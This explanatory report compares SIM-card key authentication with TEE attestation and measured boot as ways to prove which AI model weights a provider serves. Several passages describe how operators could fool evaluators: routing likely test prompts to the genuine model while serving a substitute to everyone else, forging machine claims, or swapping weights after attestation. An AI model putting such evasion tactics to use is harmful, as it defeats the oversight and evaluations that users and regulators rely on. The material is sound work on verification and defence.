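# The SIM card's sealed key as a model for proving which AI weights are running

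## The problem of knowing which model is running

A person who uses an AI model over the internet sends text to a computer and gets text back. The company that runs the computer names the model on a web page or in a label attached to the reply. Researchers have proposed several ways to replace the company's word with evidence, some using special hardware and others using only mathematics.

Suppose an outside safety evaluator sends a developer's new model several thousand prompts before release, finds that it reliably refuses to help with attacks on computer networks, and publishes a favourable report. Four months later, after customers complain, the developer retrains the model to refuse less often and serves the new version under the old name. The report now describes a model that is no longer in use, but the evaluator sees only text and has no direct way to find this out. In *Anthropic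 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) likewise writes that an evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the model the public gets. A workshop of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026 spent much of its time on this question. According to FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears both feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

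### Other reasons for wanting proof

The best-studied motive for swapping models is money, because large models are expensive to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that bills for a model with 405 billion parameters but serves one with 70 billion, or serves a quantized copy of the larger model, which stores each number less precisely and so needs less memory. The paper also mentions a fairly innocent version, in which an overloaded provider sends some requests to whichever similar model has room. A company other than the developer may also do the swapping. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service, a middleman that passes customers' requests to various models, secretly substituting one model for another to save money.

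*Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports the worry that a company might also substitute a more expensive model to inflate its test results. The article adds that a programmer may claim a leading cybersecurity model checked a piece of software for flaws, and that the people who install the software have no way to verify the claim.

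Users are sometimes told when their requests are rerouted. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed certain sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Even so, according to the article, a lawyer who offers machine-written material in court may have to identify the system that produced it, and a product name doesn't identify that system well if several models run under the name.

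The company running the model, the suspect in all of these cases, can also be the victim. An intruder or a disloyal employee might alter the weights or tamper with outgoing replies, and then the company wants proof as much as its customers do. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes another use, in which regulators check that a provider's chips are serving approved models.

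### How much the text gives away

A model's replies are often enough to tell it from very different models, but they are less reliable for telling closely related models apart. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier distinguished the writing of different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one series about 80% of the time. When they trained similar classifiers to separate four models from their own quantized copies, accuracy fell to between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the level of chance. Asking a model its name did not help much either. The models gave a family name and a developer but rarely a correct size or precision, and an operator can instruct a model to give a different name.

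Later audits have done better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that uses only visible text. The audit's estimate of substitution was 0.53 when a different base model answered and 0.04 when the same model answered with a slightly different randomness setting. The audit could also distinguish some pairs of commercial services that ran the same model at different precision, but the two services in each pair belonged to different companies, so something other than precision may explain the difference.

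A dishonest provider can make this kind of audit less likely to catch it by using the cheaper model less often. If only one reply in twenty comes from that model, the provider still saves some money, and the auditor has to detect a small difference in mostly genuine output. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this the hard and economically relevant case. The auditor cannot simply make the test more sensitive, because honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways, and an overly sensitive test would flag them as cheating.

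Safety evaluators face a worse difficulty. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that recognises likely test questions and sends them to the genuine model, but sends everything else to a substitute. Every reply the evaluator collects is then authentic, so no analysis of those replies can detect that other users are getting the substitute.

### Operator, host and verifier

The operator is the developer, cloud company or reseller that controls the computer on which the model runs. The host is that computer, including its operating system and memory. The verifier is the outside party, such as the evaluator, a customer or a regulator, that wants to know which model is running.

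An operator who controls the host chooses its operating system. The operator can also read and rewrite the memory while the model is running, record any message that enters or leaves and send it again later, and open the case. If the verifier asks for a small program on the host that reports the name of the loaded model, the operator can edit that program. The operator can also edit a log file or whatever appears on a screen shared by video. Such reports are therefore only as reliable as the operator's word, which the verifier was trying not to rely on. An intruder who takes over the host remotely gains most of the same powers, but can't open the case.

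Useful evidence therefore has to depend on something the operator cannot rewrite. The three candidates are a trusted execution environment (a part of a processor meant to protect programs and data from the rest of the host), a separate sealed device, and a mathematical proof. The proof would hold even if the operator had built every chip.

### The tools

All three candidates use a few standard pieces of cryptography, and all of them are about weights.

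Weights are the learned numbers that make one AI model differ from another. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, has about 400 billion of them. Two models can have the same program and file size but behave differently because their weights differ, for example where one has 0.37 and the other has 0.41. Retraining a model to refuse fewer requests changes its weights and may change nothing else.

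A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. The digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single weight in a model changes its digest just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as a given one. An evaluator can therefore record 64 digits instead of keeping an enormous file. But the digest isn't secret, so an operator that has deleted the evaluated model can still quote its digest years later.

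Challenge and response prevents old answers from being reused. The verifier picks a fresh random number, say 8041, and accepts only a reply computed from it. If yesterday's number was 2276, a recording of yesterday's reply will be rejected today. Real challenges are far longer, so they almost never repeat.

The reply must also depend on a secret, or anybody could compute it. In the simpler arrangement, the device and the verifier share a secret key, K. The device combines K with the challenge r to produce a short code, t = MAC(K, r), where MAC stands for "message authentication code". The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results. If the challenge is 8041 and both get 5c19, the device has K. But anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, including a regulator with a copy of K and anyone who steals that copy.

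Signatures avoid this by using a pair of keys. The device signs with a private key that it keeps, and everyone else gets the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. A chip might sign the message "challenge 8041, weights digest 2cf24dba…", and a thousand verifiers could check it with the same public key. An attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what has been loaded on a machine. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards in this field, describes the usual form, in which a device holds its own key pair, the vendor vouches for the key with a certificate, and a verifier compares the signed statements with a policy.

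Attestation depends entirely on keeping the chip's private key secret, even though the chip sits in the operator's building. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts attestation with secure boot, which stops a device from starting unapproved software. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, so the device stores no secret, whereas anyone who extracts the private key used for attestation can forge attestations at will.

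### Four separate claims

When a verifier receives a valid signature, it is tempting to conclude that the right model is running. That conclusion bundles together four claims:

1. The key claim: a genuine key answered the challenge.
2. The machine claim: that key is in the machine in question.
3. The weights claim: that machine has the stated weights loaded.
4. The output claim: this particular output came from those weights.

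A signature that checks out against the vendor's certificate supports the key claim but does not by itself support the machine claim, because the signature looks the same wherever the chip is. An operator with one compliant machine and a thousand others could use the compliant one to sign for all of them. The Trusted Computing Group's article describes a separate check for this, in which the customer compares serial numbers to learn whether the promised physical machine is doing the work.

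The weights claim can be false even on the right machine. An attestation covers only what the hardware recorded, so if that was just the operating system and the program that runs models, the operator may have loaded any weights afterwards. Even if the weights are correct, the output claim can be false, because the evaluated model could be loaded and attested while a cheaper model on another machine writes the replies.

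However, the claims need not be proved in sequence. A method that proved the output claim directly would make the other three unnecessary for many purposes, since a customer with proof that a reply came from certain weights has little reason to care which machine computed it. Mathematical proofs, such as those produced by Anthropic's prototype FlashProve, are intended to do this. A regulator who wants to know what else a data centre is running has more use for the machine and weights claims, because proofs attached to some outputs provide no information about outputs that never leave the building.

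Even together, the four claims leave the evaluator with work to do. The Trusted Computing Group notes in its article that a software digest is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit, and the same is true of a digest of weights. If the developer keeps its weights private, the evaluator cannot compute the digest itself. It then needs the proof twice, first during the test, to learn the digest of the model it is examining, and again during public use. None of the claims covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before a user's text. Ruiloba Portilla warns that changing the prompt can dramatically shift a model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

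### Why compare this with a SIM card

Mobile companies have faced a related problem for decades. A company issues a SIM card to a customer, who puts it in a phone that the company has never inspected and does not control. The customer may run altered software on the phone, and a dishonest customer would gain by having calls billed to someone else. The company relies on one small chip rather than trying to make the whole phone trustworthy. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to answer challenges without revealing it, in an exchange called authentication and key agreement (AKA).

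The parallel with AI is fairly close. The phone corresponds to the host, the customer to the operator, and the mobile company to the verifier. Because mobile companies are usually called operators too, this report calls the company that issued a card the "home operator" and uses "operator" alone for the party that controls an AI host. The home operator's task is easier in one respect, because it mostly needs the key claim. If a customer moves the card to another phone, the network still bills the right account. A verifier of AI models has to link the key to a set of weights, or to a sentence that those weights produced.

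Several publications describe uses for the SIM card other than telephone calls. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, explains in its *Common Implementation Guide to Using the SIM as a ‘Root of Trust’* (2019) how connected devices such as sensors can use the card to secure their own applications. A root of trust is the key or component that a verifier must accept without further proof. *Proof of Humanity* (2025) proposes using the card's key to help certify that a human made a piece of content.

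The closest proposal is *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (Barros, 2025), in which mobile companies would keep SIM credentials for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in secure hardware in their own data centres. An agent asked to identify itself would send the challenge to that hardware and get back an answer without having access to the key. The agent could also supply an attestation of the environment it runs in. This establishes which registered agent is calling, much as a SIM establishes which subscriber is calling. Unless the attestation also covered the weights, an owner could replace the underlying model and the agent would keep its credential. Barros is concerned with the agent's identity rather than its weights.

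*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the closest hardware proposal, a tamper-resistant "secure weight module" that would hold a model's weights and do all of the model's computing inside. No known publication proposes the SIM card as a template for attesting weights, and this report's comparison combines ideas that were published separately.

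## How a SIM card proves that it holds a key

A SIM card is a complete computer, smaller than a thumbnail. TechTerms' *UICC* describes its circuit as containing a processor, read-only memory, working memory and non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Cards commonly have at least 256 kilobytes of storage. That is enough for keys, contacts and some small programs, but it could hold less than a millionth of Llama 4 Maverick, even at one byte per weight. The phone powers the card and sends it short commands, to which the card replies. Software on the phone can therefore ask the card to do things but cannot read its memory directly.

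Engineers call the card the UICC (universal integrated circuit card). One UICC can hold several applications, including the USIM (universal subscriber identity module), which carries out authentication in 3G and later networks. Everyday usage is looser, and *Universal Integrated Circuit Card*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, treats "SIM", "USIM" and "UICC" as interchangeable. The card does not have to be removable. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, covers 5G security in TS 33.501 (2026). That specification requires the USIM to be on a UICC but permits a UICC that the owner cannot take out of the phone.

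The USIM needs an identity and a secret for authentication. The identity is a number called the IMSI, which works like a user name. A 3G phone sends it unencrypted if the network cannot recognise the subscriber any other way. The secret is the long-term key, K, a number of 128 or 256 bits. Even the shorter length allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, far too many to try one by one. The only other copy of K is in the home operator's authentication centre, which prepares challenges for subscribers' cards.

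### Using a key without reading it

3GPP's *USIM and IC card requirements* (TS 21.111) requires that data meant for the USIM's internal use, such as authentication keys, be impossible to access from outside the USIM.

A card can keep its key, K, secret because it controls which commands it carries out. When the phone sends a command to read or update a file, the card first checks that file's access conditions. For instance, it may release a list of contacts once the user has entered the right PIN. No such condition lets the phone read K. The card will use K in a calculation and release the result, but it has no command that releases K.

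The PIN is a more familiar example of the same arrangement. The card compares the digits that the user types with a stored PIN of four to eight digits, which nobody can read out. After three wrong entries in a row, the card blocks the PIN. The card itself keeps the count, so a thief cannot get more guesses by removing the card, switching off the phone between attempts or rewriting all the phone's software. The user can unblock the PIN with an eight-digit code, but ten wrong entries of that code block it permanently.

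The 5G rules are stricter and more explicit about hardware. 3GPP requires the phone to protect K with a "tamper resistant secure hardware component", and K must never be available in the clear outside that component. The algorithms that use K must also run inside it. A rule that covered only storage would let the chip send K to the phone's main processor for every calculation, and any program with access to the phone's memory could then copy it. The words "in the clear" would still allow an encrypted copy of K outside the component.

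These requirements are not evidence that a particular chip meets them. 3GPP requires that it be possible to assess the component's security, but its specifications don't cover how to do so. Researchers have recovered keys from some cards. The rules for the home operator's copy of K are less detailed. K must be protected from physical attack and must not leave the operator's secure environment unprotected, but 3GPP leaves the choice of security mechanisms to whoever builds the system.

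### What the card and the home operator compute

In authentication and key agreement (AKA), the card and the network each show the other that they have access to the key K. 3GPP's *3G Security; Security architecture* (TS 33.102, 2022) describes the process in full. The three parties are the card, the home operator and the visited network, whose radio masts the phone is using. When the subscriber is not travelling, the home operator usually runs the visited network too, but the steps are the same.

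The home operator starts by choosing two numbers. RAND is an unpredictable challenge. SQN is a sequence number, which the home operator takes from a counter that it keeps for each subscriber. It also sets the AMF, or authentication management field, a short field for instructions to the card. From these it computes:

- MAC = f1_K(SQN ‖ RAND ‖ AMF), a code showing that the challenge comes from somebody with K
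- XRES = f2_K(RAND), the response that the card ought to give
- CK = f3_K(RAND), the cipher key, for encrypting traffic on the radio link
- IK = f4_K(RAND), the integrity key, for detecting changes to control messages
- AK = f5_K(RAND), the anonymity key, for hiding SQN
- AUTN = (SQN ⊕ AK) ‖ AMF ‖ MAC, the authentication token that goes to the card along with RAND

The notation f2_K(RAND) means that the function f2 takes both K and RAND as inputs. Someone who knows RAND and the result should be unable to work out K or predict the result for a different RAND. The sign ‖ means that one string of bits follows another. MAC here refers to one particular code, rather than to a method as it did in the earlier account of challenge and response.

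The sign ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same string twice restores the original, so the same string can hide a number and later uncover it. If SQN were 10100 (20 in decimal) and AK were 01101, the hidden value would be 11001, which is all an eavesdropper without AK would see. A card that computes the same AK combines it with 11001 and gets 10100 back.

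Hiding SQN protects the subscriber's privacy. An eavesdropper who picked up the numbers 5,311, 5,312 and 5,313 in the same district could guess that they belonged to one person and track that person's movements. A home operator that sees no such risk may set AK to zero, which leaves SQN readable. According to 3GPP, the concealment protects only against passive eavesdroppers.

The lengths of the fields, and the parties that normally hold them during a successful exchange, are as follows.

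| Symbol | Meaning | Length in bits | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | long-term key | 128 or 256 | card, home operator |
| RAND | random challenge | 128 | all parties |
| SQN | sequence number | 48 | card, home operator |
| AK | anonymity key | 48 | card, home operator |
| AMF | authentication management field | 16 | all parties |
| MAC | message authentication code | 64 | all parties |
| AUTN | authentication token | 128 | all parties |
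| XRES | expected response | 32 to 128 | home operator, visited network |
| RES | the card's response | 32 to 128 | card, phone, visited network |
| CK | cipher key | 128 | all parties |
| IK | integrity key | 128 | all parties |

The home operator has some choice over the length of RES. With the shortest permitted response, someone who guessed without knowing K would succeed about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

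3GPP lets each home operator choose the algorithms for f1 to f5, because only the card and the authentication centre compute these functions and the operator controls both. Customers can therefore roam between operators that use different algorithms. The two standard sets are MILENAGE and TUAK. A draft report by 3GPP (2021) covers both, along with proprietary algorithms that a home operator may use instead.

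### The exchange step by step

Suppose a customer of a Finnish mobile company lands in Tokyo and switches on a phone.

1. The Japanese network learns the subscriber's identity from the phone and asks the Finnish company for authentication data.
2. The Finnish company's authentication centre picks a new SQN and RAND and does the calculations above. It sends back RAND, XRES, CK, IK and AUTN. Together these five values form an authentication vector, which is good for one authentication. The company may send several vectors at once.
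3. The Japanese network keeps XRES, CK and IK to itself and transmits RAND and AUTN to the phone, which passes them to the card.
4. The card computes AK from K and RAND and uses it to uncover SQN.
5. The card computes its own version of MAC from SQN, RAND and AMF. If this differs from the MAC in AUTN, the card stops.
6. The card checks whether SQN is acceptably new. If not, it stops and reports a synchronisation failure.
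7. If both checks succeed, the card returns RES = f2_K(RAND) to the phone, along with CK and IK. The phone transmits only RES.
8. The Japanese network compares RES with XRES. If they are equal, it accepts the subscriber and starts to protect the connection with CK and IK.

The order of steps 5 to 7 matters. Anybody with a radio transmitter can send a phone 256 arbitrary bits as RAND and AUTN. Until the card has checked MAC, the SQN it uncovers could be any number, so comparing it with anything is pointless. The card may compute RES early if that is more efficient, but it must not release RES until both checks have succeeded. This prevents a stranger who gets hold of a card from feeding it invented challenges and collecting the answers.

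In GSM, the second-generation system, the network sent a challenge without a token, so the card could not check who had sent it. The designers of 3G wanted the card to check the network while staying as compatible as possible with GSM, so that mobile companies could upgrade gradually. They kept GSM's challenge and response and added the token with its sequence number, an idea they adapted from an international authentication standard.

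A fresh RAND is enough to protect the home operator against replayed messages, while the card relies on the counter. If the card sent its own random challenge, the exchange would need an extra message each way, and the visited network would have to fetch the answer from the home operator because it cannot compute MAC.

When authentication fails because MAC or RES is wrong, the visited network reports this to the home operator. The report includes the subscriber's identity, the cause of the failure and the RAND, which identifies the vector that failed. The home operator may keep such reports to look for fraud, but it cannot tell from the exchange alone whether a criminal or a fault caused the failure.

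### How the counter catches a replay

Suppose the home operator's counter for a subscriber is at 20, and the highest number the card has accepted is also 20. 3GPP calls these values SQN_HE and SQN_MS.

The home operator raises its counter to 21 and prepares a vector. When the challenge arrives, the card finds that MAC is correct and that 21 is higher than 20. It records 21 as its new highest number and returns RES.

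Suppose an eavesdropper records RAND and AUTN and sends them to the same phone the next day. MAC is still correct, because the home operator made this token. But the token's sequence number, 21, is no higher than the one the card has stored, so the card withholds RES and reports a synchronisation failure.

The card can also refuse a genuine network because of an innocent fault. Suppose the home operator's database crashes, and its staff restore an old backup in which the counter is at 15. The next vector has the number 16, so the card refuses it. Without a remedy, the subscriber would have no service until the counter passed 21 again.

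The failure message contains the remedy, a value called AUTS. The card builds it from its own highest number with two more functions, f1* and f5*:

AUTS = (SQN_MS ⊕ f5*_K(RAND)) ‖ MAC-S

MAC-S = f1*_K(SQN_MS ‖ RAND ‖ AMF)

Here the card sets AMF to all zeros, so it does not have to send AMF. MAC-S shows that the number 21 comes from the card. The visited network cannot read AUTS, but forwards it to the home operator with the RAND from the failed attempt. The home operator recovers the 21 and sees that the card would refuse its next number, 17. It checks MAC-S, sets its own counter to 21 and issues a new vector with the number 22, which the card accepts.

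The home operator resets its counter only if it needs to. If its counter had been at 30 and the visited network had merely used a stale vector, the home operator would have left the counter alone and sent fresh vectors. An attacker can't move the counter by sending a false AUTS, because making a valid MAC-S requires K.

If a card receives the same challenge at different times, its resynchronisation replies may leak some bits of SQN_MS, as Borgaonkar and colleagues showed in 2019. The leak threatens the subscriber's privacy but does not expose K. 3GPP now describes a modified f5* that prevents it, and lets each home operator decide whether to use it.

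### Accepting numbers out of order

The strict rule in this example, that every number must be higher than all earlier ones, would cause too many failures in practice. A 3G network has separate parts for calls and for data, and each part collects its own vectors from the home operator. Suppose the call part collects a vector numbered 23 and the data part collects one numbered 24. If the subscriber opens a web page before making a call, the card receives 24 first. It would then reject 23 under the strict rule, even though that number has never been used.

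3GPP therefore requires cards to accept a number that arrives out of order if it is among the last 32 that the home operator generated, unless the card has another reason to refuse it, such as an age limit.

The specification suggests a way to do this without accepting any number twice. The home operator splits the 48-bit SQN into a 43-bit counter and a 5-bit index. The card keeps a list with one entry for each of the 32 possible index values. When a challenge arrives, the card compares the challenge's counter only with the entry at the challenge's index.

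In the example, the home operator could give index 1 to the call side and index 2 to the data side. Suppose the card's list has 21 at index 1 and 22 at index 2. The data side's 24 arrives first and replaces the 22. When the call side's 23 arrives, the card compares it with the 21 at index 1, accepts it and records it there. A replay of that challenge still fails, because its number is not higher than the 23 now stored at index 1.

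The card also limits how far the counter can jump forward. Otherwise, a faulty or malicious series of very high numbers could push the counter to its maximum, and once it restarted from zero, the same pair of session keys might repeat. With the step limit of 2^28 that 3GPP suggests, reaching the maximum would take more than 32,000 successful authentications.

Home operators may derive the sequence numbers from a clock instead of adding one each time. The card needs no clock, because it only compares numbers. With clock-based numbers, a home operator can also make its cards refuse vectors above a certain age, measured from the newest number the card has accepted. 3GPP points out that a card can reject an unused vector in normal operation if a visited network has held the vector for too long, so a refusal is weak evidence of an attack.

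### What the visited network can do without K

Checking a code made with a shared key normally requires the key, but the visited network can check the SIM card's response without K. The home operator computes the expected response (XRES) to a random challenge (RAND) in advance, and the visited network compares it with the card's response. This doesn't let the visited network imitate the card, because the XRES for one RAND doesn't work for the next.

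This matters a lot to mobile companies, because they have roaming agreements with foreign competitors they barely know. If the Finnish company gave K to the Japanese network, one dishonest employee in Tokyo could make working copies of the card. With a batch of five vectors, the same employee could listen in on the five sessions those vectors were used for, and perhaps pose as a genuine network to that one card. Once the card had accepted newer numbers for the same index, it would reject any leftover vectors.

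3GPP makes three assumptions that AKA does not check: the visited network handles authentication data securely, the links between networks are safe, and the user trusts the home operator. In 5G the home operator keeps more control. EAP-AKA′, one of the two authentication methods that every 5G phone must support, mixes the visited network's name into the session keys so that one network cannot pass itself off as another. The home operator's server also compares RES with XRES, instead of leaving this to the visited network. The underlying authentication vector is still the one from the 3G specification.

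An AI verifier that relied on a sealed chip with a shared key would be in a similar position to the visited network. It could check the chip without holding the key, but only while whoever held the key kept supplying it with challenges and answers. If the chip used signatures instead, the verifier would not need anyone to supply them.

### The session keys leave the card

The card keeps K but passes CK and IK to the phone. 3GPP's *Characteristics of the Universal Subscriber Identity Module (USIM) application* assigns encryption and integrity protection to the phone, and in EAP-AKA′ the USIM also returns RES, CK and IK to the phone. The phone probably does this work because a chip built to answer occasional short commands would struggle to encrypt a video call fast enough.

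Software in full control of the phone can therefore copy both session keys and read or alter the traffic they protect. It cannot work out the next pair, which depends on a new RAND and on K, so the damage from a stolen pair ends when the network stops using it.

That may take a while, because 3GPP does not require a new run of AKA for every call. A visited network can keep using an earlier pair of keys, even when its link to the home operator is down. It then recognises the subscriber by the correct use of IK in control messages, which is fresh evidence only that the phone has IK. The evidence that the card is present comes from an exchange that may have taken place hours ago.

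Even within a single authentication, the phone can answer a challenge without consulting the card. If the visited network gets no answer to a challenge, it may send the same one again. To avoid a needless synchronisation failure, the phone stores the last RAND with the card's response and repeats that response.

3GPP has rules to limit the risk from old session keys. The home operator limits how much data one pair of session keys may protect and stores that limit in the USIM. When the user removes the card, service must end immediately, and the phone must delete the user-related information it received during operation, apart from some less sensitive data such as text messages. But the phone does the counting and deleting, so a phone with altered software could ignore these rules. It could not get a fourth guess at the PIN, because the card enforces that limit itself.

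Like a SIM card, a sealed chip beside an AI processor would protect the tasks it does itself. But if it hands over a key or a result for other hardware to use, the operator's software may be able to copy or misuse that key or result.

### No information about the phone's software

None of the inputs to AKA describes the phone. The functions f2 to f5 take only K and RAND, and f1 also takes SQN and AMF. The home operator generates SQN from a counter and also sets the AMF, which has 16 bits. One bit distinguishes newer systems from 3G, seven are reserved for future standards, and the operator can use the other eight for its own purposes, such as indicating which of several keys the card should use.

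So if the customer in Tokyo replaces the phone's operating system or moves the card to a different phone, the card still gives the same RES to the same challenge. A correct RES shows that a card with the right K took part, but it gives no information about the program that carried the messages.

The network can request the phone's IMEI, a serial number that identifies the device. 3GPP states that presenting this number "is not a security feature", and the phone may send it without any protection. The phone reports the IMEI without using K, so a valid RES proves that the SIM card holds the key but does not confirm that the IMEI is correct.

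3GPP specifies one way to link a card to a particular device. A phone and a USIM can share a separate secret, and the phone then rejects any card that cannot prove it holds that secret. This check relies on the phone's own software and gives the network no evidence about the phone.

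## The case for attestation by today's server chips

Like SIM cards, many of the chips in AI data centres hold keys that never leave them. These chips can also sign a statement about the software loaded on the machine, whereas AKA gives a mobile network no information about the phone's software. Supporters of attestation therefore argue that an AI verifier can use hardware that already exists. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this ability, NVIDIA sells AI chips with it, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers with similar protection.

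Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a general design for running AI models on such chips. Its main purpose is to keep secrets from the company that runs the computer. A customer may want to hide questions and answers, and a developer may want to hide its weights. Neither can safely hand over secrets without knowing which program will receive them, so the design needs evidence of what is running.

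The design uses a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware keeps the host's operating system out of the TEE's memory, switches off debugging tools that could watch or alter the program inside, and signs statements about that program. Two recent kinds of TEE, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs its own operating system inside a real one), so companies can move existing software into the TEE without rewriting it.

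The operator still chooses what to load into the virtual machine, and could load a program that saves a copy of every customer's question. The TEE would protect that program as well as any other, so the verifier needs a reliable account of what is inside the virtual machine.

### From the factory key to the signed report

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a cloud company's server is running. The full chain of evidence has six steps.

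1. The chip's maker puts a secret key into the chip at manufacture.
2. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, vouching that the key belongs to one of its chips.
3. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware takes a digest of the first software to load. Each piece of software then takes a digest of the next piece before starting it. These digests are called measurements.
4. The measured software loads the weights and computes their digest.
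5. The evaluator sends a fresh random challenge. The chip signs a report that contains the challenge, the measurements and the digest of the weights.
6. The evaluator checks the signature against the maker's certificate and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements and the digest with the values it expects.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic report, without the weights, as

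σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce)

Here sk is the chip's secret key and the nonce is the challenge. The SIM card's response, RES = f2_K(RAND), depends only on a key and a challenge, while the chip's response also depends on the code. A server with altered software therefore gives a different response to the same challenge.

A chip usually signs its reports with a second key rather than the factory key. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in NVIDIA's H100 generation of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. The GPU makes a new attestation key each time it starts and signs the public half with the identity key that NVIDIA built in. The verifier follows the signatures from the report back to NVIDIA's certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.

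*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's processors use both a shared-key code and a signature. The processor first computes a message authentication code over the measurements, using a key that software cannot read. A small Intel program on the same machine checks this code and then signs the measurements. Outside verifiers check the signature instead of the code, so they don't need the key.

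### Keeping and checking the measurements

A program that loads late in the start-up could try to erase the record of its own arrival. To prevent this, the hardware keeps the measurements in registers that software can add to but cannot set freely. If a register starts at zero and the machine loads firmware, an operating system and a model-serving program, the register takes these values in turn:

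R1 = H(0 ‖ firmware digest)

R2 = H(R1 ‖ operating system digest)

R3 = H(R2 ‖ program digest)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A malicious program that loads third can add more entries, but nobody knows a practical way for it to find an input that brings the register to the approved value. Measured boot records what loads and leaves the verifier to decide what to do about it, whereas secure boot stops unapproved software from running.

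The verifier also needs a list of what the measurements should be. NVIDIA publishes reference values for each version of its firmware and driver, and the verifier accepts the GPU only if every measurement matches. For the program that serves the model, somebody has to read the source code and work out which measurement it should produce. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that produces the same file every time. The developer, the cloud company and the customer can then each compile the published code and compare the results. If only one of them builds the program, the others cannot be sure that the builder added nothing.

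The list of approved measurements must also be kept current. An old version of the program with a known security flaw still produces a valid report, so an attacker could run that version unless the verifier has removed it from the list. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on the quality of the TEE, trust in the chip's maker, and how current the reference list is.

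### Joining the processor's and the GPU's reports

The GPU is a separate chip from the main processor, and the operator controls the connection between them. An attestation report from the processor alone would not cover the GPU, which does most of the computation.

On a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, the two chips first agree on a session key, which encrypts everything that passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Software in the virtual machine then sends the GPU a challenge, receives a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings, and includes that report in the data it gives the processor to sign. The evaluator receives both chips' evidence, linked by the processor's signature. If the operator had connected a GPU without these protections, the GPU's report would be missing.

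Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their version of this exchange with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches security protocols for flaws. The check confirmed that an operator who controls the host could not forge or replay the evidence if the chips work as intended. It treated the processor's virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit. It did not cover an operator who reassigns the GPU, and the paper excludes physically swapping the GPU for another.

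The largest models need several GPUs, which constantly exchange data over the links between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of those links out of their 2025 paper. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems encrypt the links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so the protected area can extend across all the GPUs in a server. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for managing groups of such servers, in which each server's combined report includes evidence from its GPUs.

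A company can also connect the processor's TEE to a GPU that has no protections of its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight", because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

### Measuring the weights at load

The measured start-up does not normally cover the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the program in the TEE as a general-purpose loader that can serve many models. Such a loader has the same measurement whether it loads the model the evaluator tested or a cheaper one.

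The most direct remedy is for the program to compute a digest of the weights and put it in the report, in a field that software in the TEE can fill. The evaluator can rely on this digest, even though the processor does not check it, because the processor has measured the program that computed it and the evaluator knows from the source code that this program reports digests correctly. If the operator edits the program to report a false digest, the processor's measurement of the program changes.

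The program must copy the weights into protected memory before it computes their digest. Otherwise the operator, who controls the disk, could replace the genuine file with another after the program computes the digest but before it loads the weights.

Chantasantitam and colleagues timed this on an Intel server with an H100. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights in a 15-gigabyte file, took 14.5 seconds to load and answer one question without their measurements and 43.3 seconds with them, including 27 seconds computing digests. In a 50-question session, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds because the program measured the weights once. At the same speed, measuring a 400-gigabyte model would take about 12 minutes. That would be tolerable for a service that runs one model for days, but awkward for one that switches models every few minutes.

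### Releasing the key only to approved software

A developer can also encrypt the weights and give the decryption key only to a TEE running approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange as follows.

1. The operator copies the encrypted weights to the server. They are useless to the operator without the key.
2. The program in the TEE makes a temporary key pair and asks the hardware for a signed report that contains the temporary public key.
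3. The program sends this report to a key service, which checks the signature and the measurements.
4. If they are acceptable, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. Only the program in the TEE has the temporary private key, so only that program can recover the weights' key and decrypt the weights.

The key service encrypts its response for the TEE named in the report, so an operator can't read an intercepted response or get the key by submitting someone else's report.

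The cloud company's own key service is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there could change its rules and decrypt the weights anywhere. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine or inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, as requiring keys isolated in a TEE for models that need either of the two highest levels of protection against theft.

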